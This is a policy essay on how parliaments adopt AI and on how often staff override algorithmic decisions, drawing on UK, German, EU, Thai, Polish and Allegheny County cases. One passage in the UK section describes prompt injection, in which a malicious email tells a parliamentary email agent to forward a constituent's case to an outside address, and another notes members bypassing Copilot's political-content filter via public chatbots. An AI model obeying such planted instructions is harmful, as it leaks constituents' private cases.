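AI use is occasionally obvious without a detector. In 2026 Bill Oliver, a member of New Brunswick's legislature, read aloud the words "Here's a more natural, flowing version of that section" during a speech about advocacy offices. Beschizza (2026), in *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all*, reports that he carried on. Oliver was the last person who could have checked the text, and he didn't notice the chatbot's remark. He may still have agreed with every argument in the speech.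 But a speaker who misses a stray sentence could also miss an invented figure, which listeners would find much harder to recognise.

### Should members use AI?

Canadian members disagreed about The Economist's findings. "I think everybody's using artificial intelligence," said the Conservative Sandra Cobena, who considered it a good research tool. Her fellow Conservative Luc Berthold would keep a really good sentence written by AI, but found that AI usually failed to capture how he wanted to express himself. The Liberal Greg Fergus saw no place for AI in debating laws and representing people. Another Liberal, Ben Carr, thought that having AI write a whole speech would be "somewhat problematic" but did not object to members using it to collect their thoughts.

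The main argument for members using AI is workload. In PoliticsHome's *I use AI as an MP*, Reader says he receives more than 500 emails a week, from template campaign messages to complicated legal problems. He wants safeguards, with a person always having the final say over what his office sends. Checking 500 replies for one minute each would take more than eight hours. A member's staff can share the work, and a standard reply to a campaign needs only one careful check. Mistakes would do most harm in replies about legal problems, for which a minute is least likely to be enough.

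Tugendhat objects that debate becomes absurd when members read out what a chatbot has written. Smith thinks the trouble began with scripts from party offices, and would therefore ban all prepared speeches, whoever writes them. A member who reads out AI text without thinking may be no less independent than one who does the same with the whips' text. But AI makes such speeches easier to produce, and a member who once had to write at least part of a speech may no longer need to.

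Voters seem to accept some uses. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* describes people in Britain and Japan as open to members using AI as a tool but strongly opposed to members handing decisions over to it. "Open" may be too strong, since Suvanto and colleagues cite a survey by Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara in which nearly half of British respondents did not support members using AI assistants.

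### Should members disclose it?

Suvanto and colleagues searched the British and Swedish texts for the names of chatbots and related terms, and found no disclosure of AI use. They call this an "egregious violation" of guidelines such as the IPU's, which recommend labelling AI-assisted documents, though they acknowledge that the guidelines aren't binding. The charge seems too strong for members who may never have heard of the guidelines. Few chambers in COSAC's survey had trained their members, and any binding rules may apply only to staff, as they do in the Polish Sejm.

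The best-known case of late disclosure is from Porto Alegre, Brazil, where in 2023 the city councillor Ramiro Rosário had ChatGPT write a bill to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously, and he revealed its origin only after it became law, according to Unbias the News' *Is AI becoming democracy's little helper?*. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law* approves of his use of AI but argues he should have told the council before the vote.

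Rosário's fellow councillors could read the bill before they voted, but they might have read it more closely if they had known that a chatbot wrote it. According to Chalmers, Suvanto makes the related argument that AI text is often so well written and persuasive that even the person using it may miss the errors. A label could be useful if it prompted colleagues to check facts and legal references.

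The main reason to doubt that members should have to disclose their use of AI is that they don't usually disclose which sentences came from an adviser, a lobby group or the party office. One counterargument is that an adviser can explain where a figure came from and may refuse to write something false, while a chatbot may invent the figure. But this is a better argument for making members show their sources than for making them name their software, because a figure from a lobbyist can also be false.

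According to Unbias the News, some lawmakers voluntarily disclose their use of AI to show how innovative they are. Lawmakers who disclose for publicity will tend to choose successes, so their accounts can't show how often AI misleads members.

A compulsory label would need a clear threshold. Carr distinguishes between writing a speech and collecting one's thoughts, but Berthold's single good sentence falls between the two. If the rule covered all research with AI, and Cobena is right that everybody uses it, nearly every speech would carry the label and listeners would soon ignore it. If the rule covered only speeches written entirely by AI, a member could avoid it by rewriting the opening. Canada's New Democrats are developing an AI policy for their MPs' offices with the union that represents their parliamentary staff. Those staff may well be the people entering the prompts.

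## Reports from inside parliamentary administrations

The officials who ran parliamentary AI projects can explain why a parliament dropped one tool and kept another, which can't be learned from surveys of which chambers use AI or from counts of speeches that sound AI-written. In April 2026, Sarah Davies of the UK House of Commons and Silke Albin of the German Bundestag described their work to other senior parliamentary officials in Istanbul. In May, officials from 23 parliaments met in Rome to discuss their failures as well as their successes. However, many of these officials are judging projects for which they were responsible.

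### What the UK Parliament kept, dropped and paused

The Table Office checks written questions against the rules of the House of Commons. When the number of questions rose sharply, developers spent several months working on AI tools for the office, starting with an automatic editor. They made more progress on a new form of search, which Davies credits with making duplicates much easier to spot. The office kept the search and dropped the editor. As an emergency measure, it also reduced the number of rules that applied to questions. The search has saved some staff time, but accounts of how much vary.

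Kevin Hollinrake asked in August how accurate the duplicate finder was. The reply, which UK Parliament published in September, gave the tool's 80% similarity threshold but no error rate. The threshold determines which earlier questions the tool lists, but it doesn't show how often the tool is right. Questions about ambulance delays in Leeds and in Leicester may be more than 80% similar and still need separate answers. The tool may also miss a duplicate written in completely different words, and the reply recommends it for "identical or near identical" text.

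Staff still have to judge each match, which they can do well because both questions are short and can be read side by side. But they may never see a duplicate that the tool fails to list. The Table Office also still uses an older search system. If clerks recorded every duplicate that the older system found and the new tool missed, the House could give the next member who asks at least a rough measure of the new tool's accuracy.

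The way people had shared documents in the past caused problems for the full version of Copilot, which searches everything a user can open. A clerk is unlikely to come across a privileged draft through a forgotten sharing link, but the assistant might quote from it. The problem was discovered only after Parliament had tried the tool. Staff are now checking old permissions, and teams are supposed to improve how they manage their files. According to the IPU, participants in Rome suggested labelling sensitive documents so that AI tools ignore them. This would not protect sensitive documents that staff forget to label.

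Parliament can correct its own permissions, but it can't change Microsoft's safety filters. Its digital service is investigating with Microsoft why Copilot blocks some political content, such as the MP's newsletter. In the meantime, a member who gets a refusal can paste the same text into a public chatbot, so members may end up doing legitimate political work in tools that Parliament hasn't approved because of a filter designed to prevent political manipulation.

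Parliament wants to put three of its four agent pilots into regular use. In one of these, for its contact centre, ordinary Copilot inexplicably began answering in French, but a purpose-built agent did better. Developers are rebuilding the fourth, which sorts a member's email, with a different Microsoft tool at a fraction of the monthly cost.

Copilot agents cost about a penny per prompt, whereas ordinary Copilot has no per-prompt charge. If an agent needed three prompts per email, it would cost £15 a week for a member who receives 500 emails a week, and about £500,000 a year for all 650 members at that volume. An email agent also has to read messages from strangers. Participants at the Rome meeting warned of "prompt injection", in which someone hides instructions for an agent in the material it processes. A malicious email could contain an instruction to forward a constituent's case to an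 outside address.

Parliament aims to have 1,000 active Copilot users by April 2027. Davies says officials are still agreeing how to evaluate this stage, with a focus on value for money and the productivity of whole teams. Those are better measures than the number of users. But the target came before the evaluation criteria, so Parliament risks counting 1,000 users as a success in itself.

### Eight questions to settle before a project starts

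Davies warns that AI projects in the UK Parliament could come through four pipelines at once: one specifically for AI, a savings programme in the Commons, the seven "value streams" used to organise digital work, and "citizen development", in which staff build tools themselves. One team may then not know what another has already built. For example, an outside contractor's project on e-petitions made less progress on search than on other features, and Parliament is still learning how to share its own work with contractors.

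Several boards and committees oversee these pipelines, and a steering group under the Speaker gives members a say. Davies calls bringing all this together "a considerable leap of synthesis". Her own suggestion is to simplify evaluation. Before a project starts, the developers, the future users and a manager from the office concerned would meet to agree answers to eight questions:

1. What problem are we trying to solve?
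2. Do we need digital technology or AI, or could we change the process?
3. How much time do staff have to explain their work, and when will they be too busy?
4. Who leads the project on each side, and who deals with problems they can't resolve?
5. How long could it take, and what could throw it off course?
6. When do decisions become final, and in what ways might the project end?
7. What will we tell people about its purpose, cost and likely benefits?
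8. Where might we disagree or misunderstand each other, and what is the fallback?

The second question would have been useful to the Table Office, which spent months on an editor before it reduced the number of rules. The third matters because users have little time. A committee clerk with 400 submissions to read before a hearing can't also spend the week explaining her work to a developer. The sixth and seventh make it harder to redefine success later. The Central Bank of Ireland achieved much the same by registering its trial in advance.

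But the plan has a serious gap for a tool that needs human oversight. None of the eight questions covers timing the work before the tool arrives, counting the tool's errors or deciding who will check its output. The seventh leaves room for technical assessments, but a team could answer all eight without finding out whether the tool had saved time. Davies also recommends the British government's new framework for assessing digital benefits, which could fill part of this gap because it includes evidence of productivity and quality.

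The plan was still being tested in April. Parliament will also apply it to projects that are finished or nearly finished. This may be less informative, because people who know how a project ended can easily believe they expected that outcome.

### Seventy testers in the Bundestag

The Bundestag gave a chatbot to about 70 testers from 26 divisions of its administration and asked them to find uses for it. The four-month programme, called AI Pioneers, ended in September 2025. Testers had weekly meetings and an internal chat channel, and the programme collected 136 use cases. Albin concludes that hands-on experience, exchanges between colleagues and documented examples are "far more effective" than introducing AI from the top down.

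The Bundestag had no top-down rollout to compare with AI Pioneers, so this is the organisers' judgement and not a measured result. It is plausible, because British officials and Chinese teachers also described becoming interested when colleagues showed them what AI could do. Participants at the Rome meeting reached a similar conclusion. But senior officials still had to set up AI Pioneers, supply the chatbot and let 70 people spend time on it. Parliaments that rely on staff to teach each other still need to give them time to do so.

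The testers used open-source models on the Bundestag's own server. This setup met its data protection requirements, but the models were less capable than commercial chatbots. The administration is now evaluating outside suppliers, and it sensibly found out what staff wanted before signing a contract. However, what the testers learned about the chatbot's failures may be out of date by the time their colleagues get a more capable one.

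Albin admits that the reduction in workload has been subjective, although some of the Bundestag's projects would be easy to measure. One pilot suggests keywords for press articles. Up to 800 new articles arrive each day, and a team of seven editors assigns each one up to eight keywords from a list of 6,500. The administration could time the editors with and without the software, and compare the software's suggestions with the keywords editors chose for older articles. Albin reports that the pilot demonstrated tangible benefits but gives no figures.

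The subtitles on the Bundestag's live broadcasts are a good example of practical human oversight. Since 2021, AI has transcribed plenary sittings while a supervisor watches the text and corrects it. The supervisor can hear the original speech and change the subtitles immediately, which meets two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. Staying attentive is harder because the broadcasts now run to around 1,000 hours a year. Here too, the Bundestag could measure how many errors remain by comparing a sample of subtitles with the official record.

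Speech recognition has not obviously saved parliaments money. Davies knew of no other parliament that had cut its costs by using it for transcription, and said the Bundestag had expanded its services instead. The Commons hopes to save money on subtitles for its chambers and spend it on subtitles for select committees. Measuring only spending would miss the benefit to deaf viewers of the committees.

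### The projects that officials leave out

Davies told the Istanbul conference about an abandoned editor, a paused rollout and an assistant that switched to French. Albin mentioned no tool that the Bundestag had given up. The Bundestag may have chosen its projects better, or Albin may have seen no reason to mention failures in a short speech. An earlier initiative had identified around 180 possible uses of AI in the Bundestag by the end of 2024, but Albin gave only three examples of applications in productive use. Most of the other ideas may have been impractical, too expensive or not yet started.

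Reports that leave out failures can mislead other parliaments even if every success story is true. Suppose ten parliaments try an email agent, eight abandon it, and the other two present theirs at a conference. The audience will hear that email agents work. An official who knew about all ten would expect an 80% chance of failure and might spend the money on something else.

The Rome meeting was held to discuss obstacles and failures, and its summary is franker than most conference reports. It doesn't name the parliaments in its examples, which probably helped people speak openly but means readers can't check the details. The participants also came from a network that the IPU describes as a group of advanced parliaments, so their parliaments are likely to have more staff and better data than most. Parliaments could reduce the bias in such reports by publishing a list of AI projects when they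 begin, so that anyone could see two years later which ones had disappeared.

Outsiders can report some of the failures that internal accounts leave out. In October 2024 the European Parliament chose Anthropic's Claude to answer the public's questions about its historical archive. *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025), from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), reported that the system gave false answers and could not accurately name the first president of the European Commission. ICCL was looking for faults, and a few wrong answers don't show how often the system was wrong. The model is also old now. Even so, institutions should test questions with well-known answers before launch.

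The IPU's reporting is much more positive about the same institution. According to its *From vision to action* (2026), the European Parliament began its first generative AI project with one employee, aged 62, and a budget of less than €10,000. The account shows that a parliament can start cheaply, but it doesn't cover how accurate the result was.

### The European Parliament's own platform

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* that about 2,100 people, roughly 20% of the Parliament's staff, were using AI every day by July 2026. That month, several committee chairs warned about members and assistants relying on AI to draft amendments. The signs included a surge in amendments that needed translation, recognisable drafting styles and occasional references to laws that don't exist.

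The administration's response is the EPGenAI Hub, a platform that gives members and staff access to several AI models so that they don't have to paste draft laws into public chatbots. In July officials were testing it and thought they might begin the rollout in September. In early November, *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Parliament was still building it. It is too early to say whether members and staff will give up public chatbots for it.

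Members had asked for something similar in a resolution on the Parliament's 2024 budget. They requested AI tools for members and staff that ran on the Parliament's own premises and met each group's needs, according to the European Parliament's *Discharge 2024*. The resolution passed by 431 votes to 131, but it covered the whole budget, so the vote doesn't measure support for AI.

The test version of the Hub only partly meets that request. It includes open models from Meta, OpenAI and Mistral but connects to ChatGPT and Claude through external calls, according to Monitor's *Evropski poslanci bodo začeli uporabljati umetno inteligenco* (2026). TechRadar's *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’* likewise describes a mix of the Parliament's infrastructure and external hosting. An assistant who uploads a confidential draft therefore needs to know which models process it in-house, unless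 the Hub blocks the others for such documents.

The Hub may protect confidential drafts, but it does little about the committee chairs' other complaints. Hosting a model in Brussels instead of California doesn't make it less likely to invent a law, and a convenient official tool could increase the number of amendments. The Hub would do more for accuracy if it checked every legal reference against the EU's database before a member submitted an amendment. This would be much easier than assessing the amendment's merits.

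Alessandro Chiocchetti, the European Parliament's secretary-general, described a member who had received incorrect legal advice from an AI tool. *Le Parlement européen met en garde contre les dérives de l'IA*, in Le Monde Informatique, identifies the tool as ChatGPT. The Parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove the advice wrong, though the member probably got it in less than a minute. When people can use AI to produce a legal argument so quickly and somebody else has to refute it, they have little incentive to check it first. Any time savings the member reported would also leave out the lawyers' two days.

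Chiocchetti wants members to remain responsible for drafting and assessing laws, but thinks AI could help sort large numbers of amendments. Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, accepts that AI can help draft amendments but not that it can replace debate between members (Kitson, 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*). Members disagree about how much they should use AI. The Irish member Barry Andrews told Politico that he understood why colleagues with a heavy workload used it for drafting, but regarded such tasks as "core democratic functions" that voters had elected him to perform.

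The administration is preparing guidelines on disclosing AI use, keeping sensitive files out of public tools and checking all output. Staff have had to label AI-assisted work since 2024. Members, whose amendments prompted the alarm, don't have to disclose AI use, and making them do so may require a change to the Parliament's rules of procedure.

### Shadow AI as a sign of unmet need

Participants at the Rome meeting saw shadow AI partly as a sign that official tools fall short, so they mainly recommended that parliaments offer trusted alternatives, clear guidelines and training. They thought that bans alone rarely work because the demand remains.

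One institution built a library of approved connections (application programming interfaces) that unofficial tools can use to reach AI models. Staff can keep the tools they built themselves, but the tools' requests now pass through infrastructure the institution has tested. This is a clever compromise for staff who build their own tools. It does less for those who open a chatbot's website on their own phones, and it doesn't make any tool more accurate.

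Staff may turn to shadow AI because official tools don't meet their needs, but they may also not know the rules, or prefer a chatbot they already use at home even though the official one would do the job. A parliament could ask staff which tasks they use outside tools for, promise not to punish them for answering, and check whether such use falls after it provides an alternative for those tasks. If it doesn't fall, a lack of suitable tools was probably not the cause.

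Political scientist Beatriz Rey argues in *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026) that an official tool can draw on the institution's own records, an advantage that a public chatbot can't easily match. A general chatbot may guess what it means for a bill to be "in committee", whereas a tool connected to the chamber's records can look up which committee has the bill and what has happened to it. The National Assembly of Mauritius set rules for AI before deploying anything, then built a portal that uses its own parliamentary data. Rey presents this as support for "Institutional AI", an approach developed by the POPVOX Foundation, which publishes her newsletter, so her favourable assessment needs some independent confirmation. But her argument fits the Technology Acceptance Model well, since access to the records makes a tool more useful.

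Chile's Chamber of Deputies relies more on disclosure. According to Rey, every institutional document must carry a colour-coded declaration of how much AI contributed, and nobody may cite a fully automated document as an official source. The citation ban gives authors a good reason to involve a person, but also a reason to exaggerate that person's role. Somebody who changes two sentences in an AI draft may choose a colour that indicates less AI involvement. The declaration would be more credible if the Chamber sometimes asked authors to show what they had checked.

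### How Thailand's Senate persuaded its senior members

At a conference in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025, the Thai senator Nophadol In-na said of introducing AI to senior colleagues that "it was very difficult to convince them". The Senate held several workshops where these colleagues saw other members using AI successfully. It had first aligned its digital plan with Thailand's national AI strategy. The tools available to senators include AI search across data systems that the Senate had connected.

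In-na attributes the change of mind to the workshops, but he was also the person promoting AI, and IPU gives no figures for how many senators attended or still used the tools months later. His account is still useful because it covers elected members, whom trials in government departments leave out. Senior senators can ignore an instruction from the administration, but they may be more willing to listen to a colleague with the same job and the same doubts.

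A workshop that shows only successful examples could also lead members to trust AI too much. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people's reliance on an assistant started high and fell when they saw evidence of its errors. Including a convincing but false legal reference would give senators a better idea of what they need to check. It might also persuade fewer of them, which is a good reason not to judge such workshops only by how many people they persuade.

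Most of the Kuala Lumpur participants came from parliaments that were still using AI informally or running pilots. One delegate complained of "a complete disconnect" between politicians and administrative staff, who had done a lot of work without communicating with each other. The testers in AI Pioneers, for example, all came from the administration, so its lessons about hands-on learning may not apply to members of the Bundestag, who have their own offices and less time for weekly meetings. The Bundestag is preparing a toolbox for both members and the administration, with example prompts, lists of approved applications and advice on what to avoid.

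### Leadership and the people to carry it out

The four parliaments have organised AI in quite different ways:

| | Leadership | Help for staff | Involvement of members | Main tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Parliament | Several boards and up to four pipelines | Guidance, training and pilots | Speaker's steering group | Copilot and tools built in-house |
| Bundestag | Broad task force | Four-month chatbot trial | Toolbox in preparation | Open-source chatbot on its own server |
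| European Parliament | Secretary-general and political leaders | Rules since 2024, demonstrations of the Hub | Demonstrations of the Hub | Mixture of in-house and external models |
| Thai Senate | Plan aligned with national strategy | Not described | Workshops with colleagues | Search across connected data |

None of these arrangements is clearly the best, because the parliaments report different kinds of results. The UK Parliament has the most complicated leadership but also reports its failures most candidly, so parliaments with simpler structures may look more successful only because they are less candid. The Bundestag's leaders deliberately regulate and plan only for what they already know, and use pilots to learn the rest. This suits technology that changes quickly, provided somebody evaluates each pilot before it becomes a permanent service. In Brussels, members' use of AI was causing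 problems before the administration had a platform to offer them.

These accounts cover staff concerns less than they cover tools. Albin refers to fear but doesn't say what people were afraid of. The Rome participants advised parliaments to address fears of replacement openly, and noted that managers have to promote AI to teams that are anxious about it. Officials who run AI projects may be poorly placed to report on these concerns, since employees who fear for their jobs have reason to keep quiet in front of them. An anonymous survey or a union would probably get fuller answers.

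The participants' main obstacle is a lack of capacity, which is partly a staffing problem. Only a few parliaments have dedicated AI posts, and most add the work to existing jobs. Albin believes that the Bundestag can't simply hire AI experts and must train its own employees. Training takes employees away from their usual work, so even a free chatbot requires staff time that many parliaments lack.

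To stop essential work from falling between departments, the Rome meeting proposed that parliaments explicitly assign five functions. For the committee clerk's summariser, they might look like this:

| Function | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic authority over AI | A senior official who can refuse to buy the summariser |
| Coordination across the organisation | Someone who knows that another committee is already testing one |
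| Ownership of a particular product | Someone who retests it when the model changes |
| Creating the right conditions for front-line staff | A manager who provides training and time to check |
| Day-to-day use | The clerk |

The list of functions would have helped with several problems described above, but it doesn't include an independent check of how often the tool is wrong. Unless the product's owner takes this on, it will fall to the clerk, whose count will leave out any errors she misses. The owner may also be reluctant to publish a bad result about a product he chose. Making the check a sixth function, held by someone outside the project, would avoid both problems.

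A named product owner matters most when something changes without warning. One parliament's supplier switched off the model it was using only two weeks before the Rome meeting. Participants recommended that parliaments know which suppliers they depend on and have a plan for losing one. They did not conclude that parliaments should build everything themselves, which would cost more and probably produce worse tools.

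Open models offer some protection, because a parliament that runs a copy on its own server can keep using it after the developer stops supporting it. This complicates the argument in Brussels over American technology. In November 2026 members of the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that called, among other things, for EU institutions to prioritize European AI tools, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). Most of the models in the Hub are American, but Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS are open, so the Parliament could keep running them even if relations with their developers broke down, a protection it lacks for ChatGPT and Claude.

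Participants in Rome worried that AI is taking over the tasks through which junior staff learned how their institution works. A parliament could lose expertise this way for years without noticing, whereas losing a supplier causes an immediate crisis. A new clerk who searches old questions by hand for a duplicate also learns how ministers avoid answering and which topics keep coming back. The Commons tool finds the duplicate faster, but she learns less by using it. Nobody in Rome offered a measurement of this loss or a tested remedy. A parliament could start by having new clerks search for duplicates themselves before they see the tool's list, which would train them and reveal some of the duplicates that the tool misses.

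## Staff overrides and missed errors in live use

None of the parliaments described so far has published how often its staff correct an AI tool. Better records exist for older decision-support systems in job centres and child protection offices, where the software stored both its recommendation and the official's decision. From these it is possible to calculate an override rate, which depends on how often the tool is wrong as well as on how staff respond:

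override rate = (share of results that are wrong × share of those that staff change) + (share that are right × share of those that staff change)

Staff who change 0.6% of results may be catching every error of a tool that is wrong 0.6% of the time, or only 3% of the errors of a tool that is wrong 20% of the time. Managers can easily assume the first. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, quote a police modeller whose system for predicting road accidents looked almost 100% accurate to senior managers because very few of its 40 million records involved a crash. Only 20% of its warnings were right.

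### Poland's job centres

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. People in the second profile had the widest choice, while those in the third, about a third of the total, received almost no help in practice. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the score came from 24 pieces of information, eight from the registration file and most of the rest from an interview. Staff had the final say over each profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* cites labour ministry figures showing that staff changed only 0.58% of profiles.

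Almost half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how to do it. The average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people, and 0.58% of that caseload is between one and two people.

Counsellors had to justify each change in writing, and an on-screen warning reminded them that the software recorded the justification. Interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds a question, so typing a justification would have added noticeably to the work. AlgorithmWatch also reports that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

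The low override rate probably doesn't mean that the profiles were good. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Nobody measured how many profiles were wrong, but staff relied on results that many of them did not value.

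In its training materials, the ministry had also told counsellors that they could change a profile if they sensed a mismatch between a person's attitude and their answers, out of concern that unemployed people would lie to get more help. It had not designed the override mainly to catch the system's mistakes.

Counsellors had much more influence over the profiles than the 0.58% override rate suggests, because they chose which answers to enter. One question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, none of which covered homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless person, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if the problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and poor self-presentation if it seemed to be hygiene. Another approach was to ensure the person was placed in the third profile whatever the score. Unemployed people could not see the answers and had no appeal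 procedure. Some of these judgements hurt the person concerned, and none would appear in a count of overrides.

Practice also varied between offices in ways that a national average does not show. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes some clerks who let the computer decide, others who treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and others who adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted.

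Poland's job centres used the system until 2019, according to GISWatch, a review of digital rights. The Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have decided what data the system could use. The government then chose to abolish the system, a decision that had little to do with staff overrides.

### A fault in Allegheny County's risk scores

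Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports possible neglect, hotline staff decide whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator to the family. The tool uses county records to estimate the risk that a child will later be removed from home or reported again, and shows staff a score from 1 to 20. If the score for risk of removal is 18 or higher, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and only a supervisor can decide against an investigation.

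For about the first year and a half, a technical fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, often a zero where the records held another value. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores staff had seen with those they should have seen. The fault had accidentally created the kind of test the EDPS suggests, in which reviewers are deliberately shown known errors.

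| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases labelled "mandatory" | 66% |
| Cases wrongly labelled "mandatory" | 57% |
| Score shown as 11–15, but too low | almost 60% |
| Other cases with a score shown as 11–15 | around 30% |

Staff did best when the tool had underestimated the risk. They investigated these cases about twice as often as other cases with the same displayed score. This seems to have been justified, since more than half of the investigations of underestimated cases led the county to provide services, compared with 15% of investigations of the other cases.

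The hotline staff did less well at rejecting exaggerated scores. They overrode 43% of the mistaken "mandatory" labels, but also up to 34% of the correct ones. In signal detection terms, their d′ was at least 0.2, compared with a starting value of 1.9 for the reviewer in the invented example of 1,000 summaries. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the staff, because a family with a correctly calculated score does not always need an investigation, and a family with a miscalculated score may need one if the caller has described something alarming.

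De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff may have coped with the fault because they could still open the original records, had time to do so, and had learned the job before the tool existed. The data came from past decisions, so the researchers could not test which of these mattered.

If experience from before the tool helped screeners catch its errors, that protection may be weakening. By 2021, at least four of nine call screeners interviewed in one study had never done the job without the tool. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of hotline screening, advises agencies with high staff turnover to find ways to preserve institutional knowledge when they introduce algorithms.

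The fault also lasted a long time, even though staff were compensating for it case by case. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have noticed it if the tool had shown the information behind each score, although staff might also have trusted that display and stopped opening the records. Gaube and colleagues' "systemic" layer of oversight is meant to catch such faults.

### Racial disparities with and without the staff

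Reviewers can also change who bears the cost of a system's errors. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the decisions of Allegheny's staff with what would have happened if the county had simply investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. The county later supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the calculations:

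| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20 points |
| Staff with the tool, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| Tool alone, corrected data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool, corrected data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The staff investigated fewer children overall, which could by itself shrink the absolute gap between Black and white children, but the relative gap shrank too. In the corrected data, the staff investigated Black children 16% more often than white children, compared with 36% more often under the tool alone.

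In the original data, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the staff, but in the corrected data it was two points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was better.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", because the county never meant it to decide without people. Comparing decisions from before and after the tool arrived, they found that it had reduced the gap by 3.3 points, mostly among the high-risk cases that the "mandatory" label affects. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so they have an interest in the result. A simpler before-and-after comparison in the corrected data gives a much smaller reduction, from 7.8 points to 7.1.

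The two sets of findings are compatible. The tool alone would have treated Black and white children more unequally than the staff did, and the staff were probably a little more even-handed with the tool than without it. The county would therefore have had reason to worry about removing either. A smaller gap doesn't prove the decisions were better, since the risk to children may differ between the groups. Rittenhouse and colleagues found fewer missed cases and fewer unnecessary investigations for both groups, but they judged this by later removals from home, which depend partly on the same agency's decisions.

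The tool is still in use, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. In November 2018, a new version replaced the one in these studies, so the override rates may have changed.

### Why Allegheny's staff disagreed more often

Even within Allegheny, the override rate depends on what researchers count. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff rejected 34% of the "mandatory" labels they saw. Cheng and colleagues used recalculated labels, counted children and got 21%. News coverage on the Pulitzer Center's website about their research reports that staff disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. The Polish rate covers every profile, so it is not directly comparable with any of these. Still, different counting rules are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

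| | Polish job centres | Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 0.58% of all profiles | 21–34% of "mandatory" labels |
| Time | About five minutes per interview | Call screener and supervisor both consider the case |
| Information | Registration data and the clerk's own entries | The call itself and county records |
| Discretion | Clerk could change the profile | Supervisor could reject even a "mandatory" label |
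| Cost of disagreeing | Written reasons for every change | Written reasons for rejecting a "mandatory" label |

Both systems required a justification for overrides, so that requirement can't be the whole explanation. Allegheny's staff were under pressure too. Some told researchers in 2021 that an analytics team monitored how often they rejected "mandatory" labels, and that they sometimes accepted a label against their own judgement. The office was also busy, with more than 80 screening decisions a day according to Allegheny County DHS (2024).

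The information available to staff is a more convincing explanation. An Allegheny call screener had heard the caller and could suspect, for example, that separated parents were reporting each other out of spite. The tool received at most the type of allegation from the call. The screener also assessed the case before running the tool, and so already had an opinion to compare with the score. A Polish clerk, by contrast, saw a profile calculated largely from answers the clerk had just typed in. A clerk who disliked the result could change an answer without justifying it.

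These are only two agencies, and they differ in many other ways. But the contrast supports asking reviewers for a preliminary judgement, and suggests that institutions should be wary of having someone review a tool's output when the tool is their only source of information about the case.

### Better decisions without following the score

A tool can still be useful when staff often override it. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in a working child protection agency. The trial had 4,681 observations and used Colorado hospital records to measure the results. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could consult a risk score from 1 to 20. Using it was voluntary, and no score triggered a default decision. The teams consulted it in at least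 73% of the decisions where it was available.

Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams chose different families to investigate, but they investigated no more families overall and no more of the children with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that with the score, they didn't have to search through a family's history and could focus more on what had recently changed at home.

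An override log would not have shown this benefit, because the teams improved their decisions without following the score more closely. Green wants agencies to have field evidence like this study's before they combine people with an algorithm. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the tool would have done alone, but this estimate relies on statistical modelling because the agency could not legally let an algorithm decide. A broader index of harm to children improved slightly, by 0.05 standard deviations. The apparent reductions in disparities in harm were not statistically significant at the usual thresholds, and only 4% of the children were Black.

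The teams knew what information went into the score, discussed each family together and had facts that weren't in the algorithm's data. A benefits officer working alone through a queue of flagged files has none of these advantages, so the trial is weak evidence that human review would work equally well in that setting.

### When leaders ignore the warnings

Staff can correct a case only if the institution accepts that it is wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread people's annual income evenly across the year, so many people with irregular work appeared to have under-reported their earnings. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that this method had no proper legal basis. Compliance officers later told managers that the debts were wrong. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against such debts, but the department continued the scheme without appealing.

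Australia's Robodebt scheme collapsed in 2019, when the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, whom it had pursued for a debt. The government repaid or cancelled debts for hundreds of thousands of people. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

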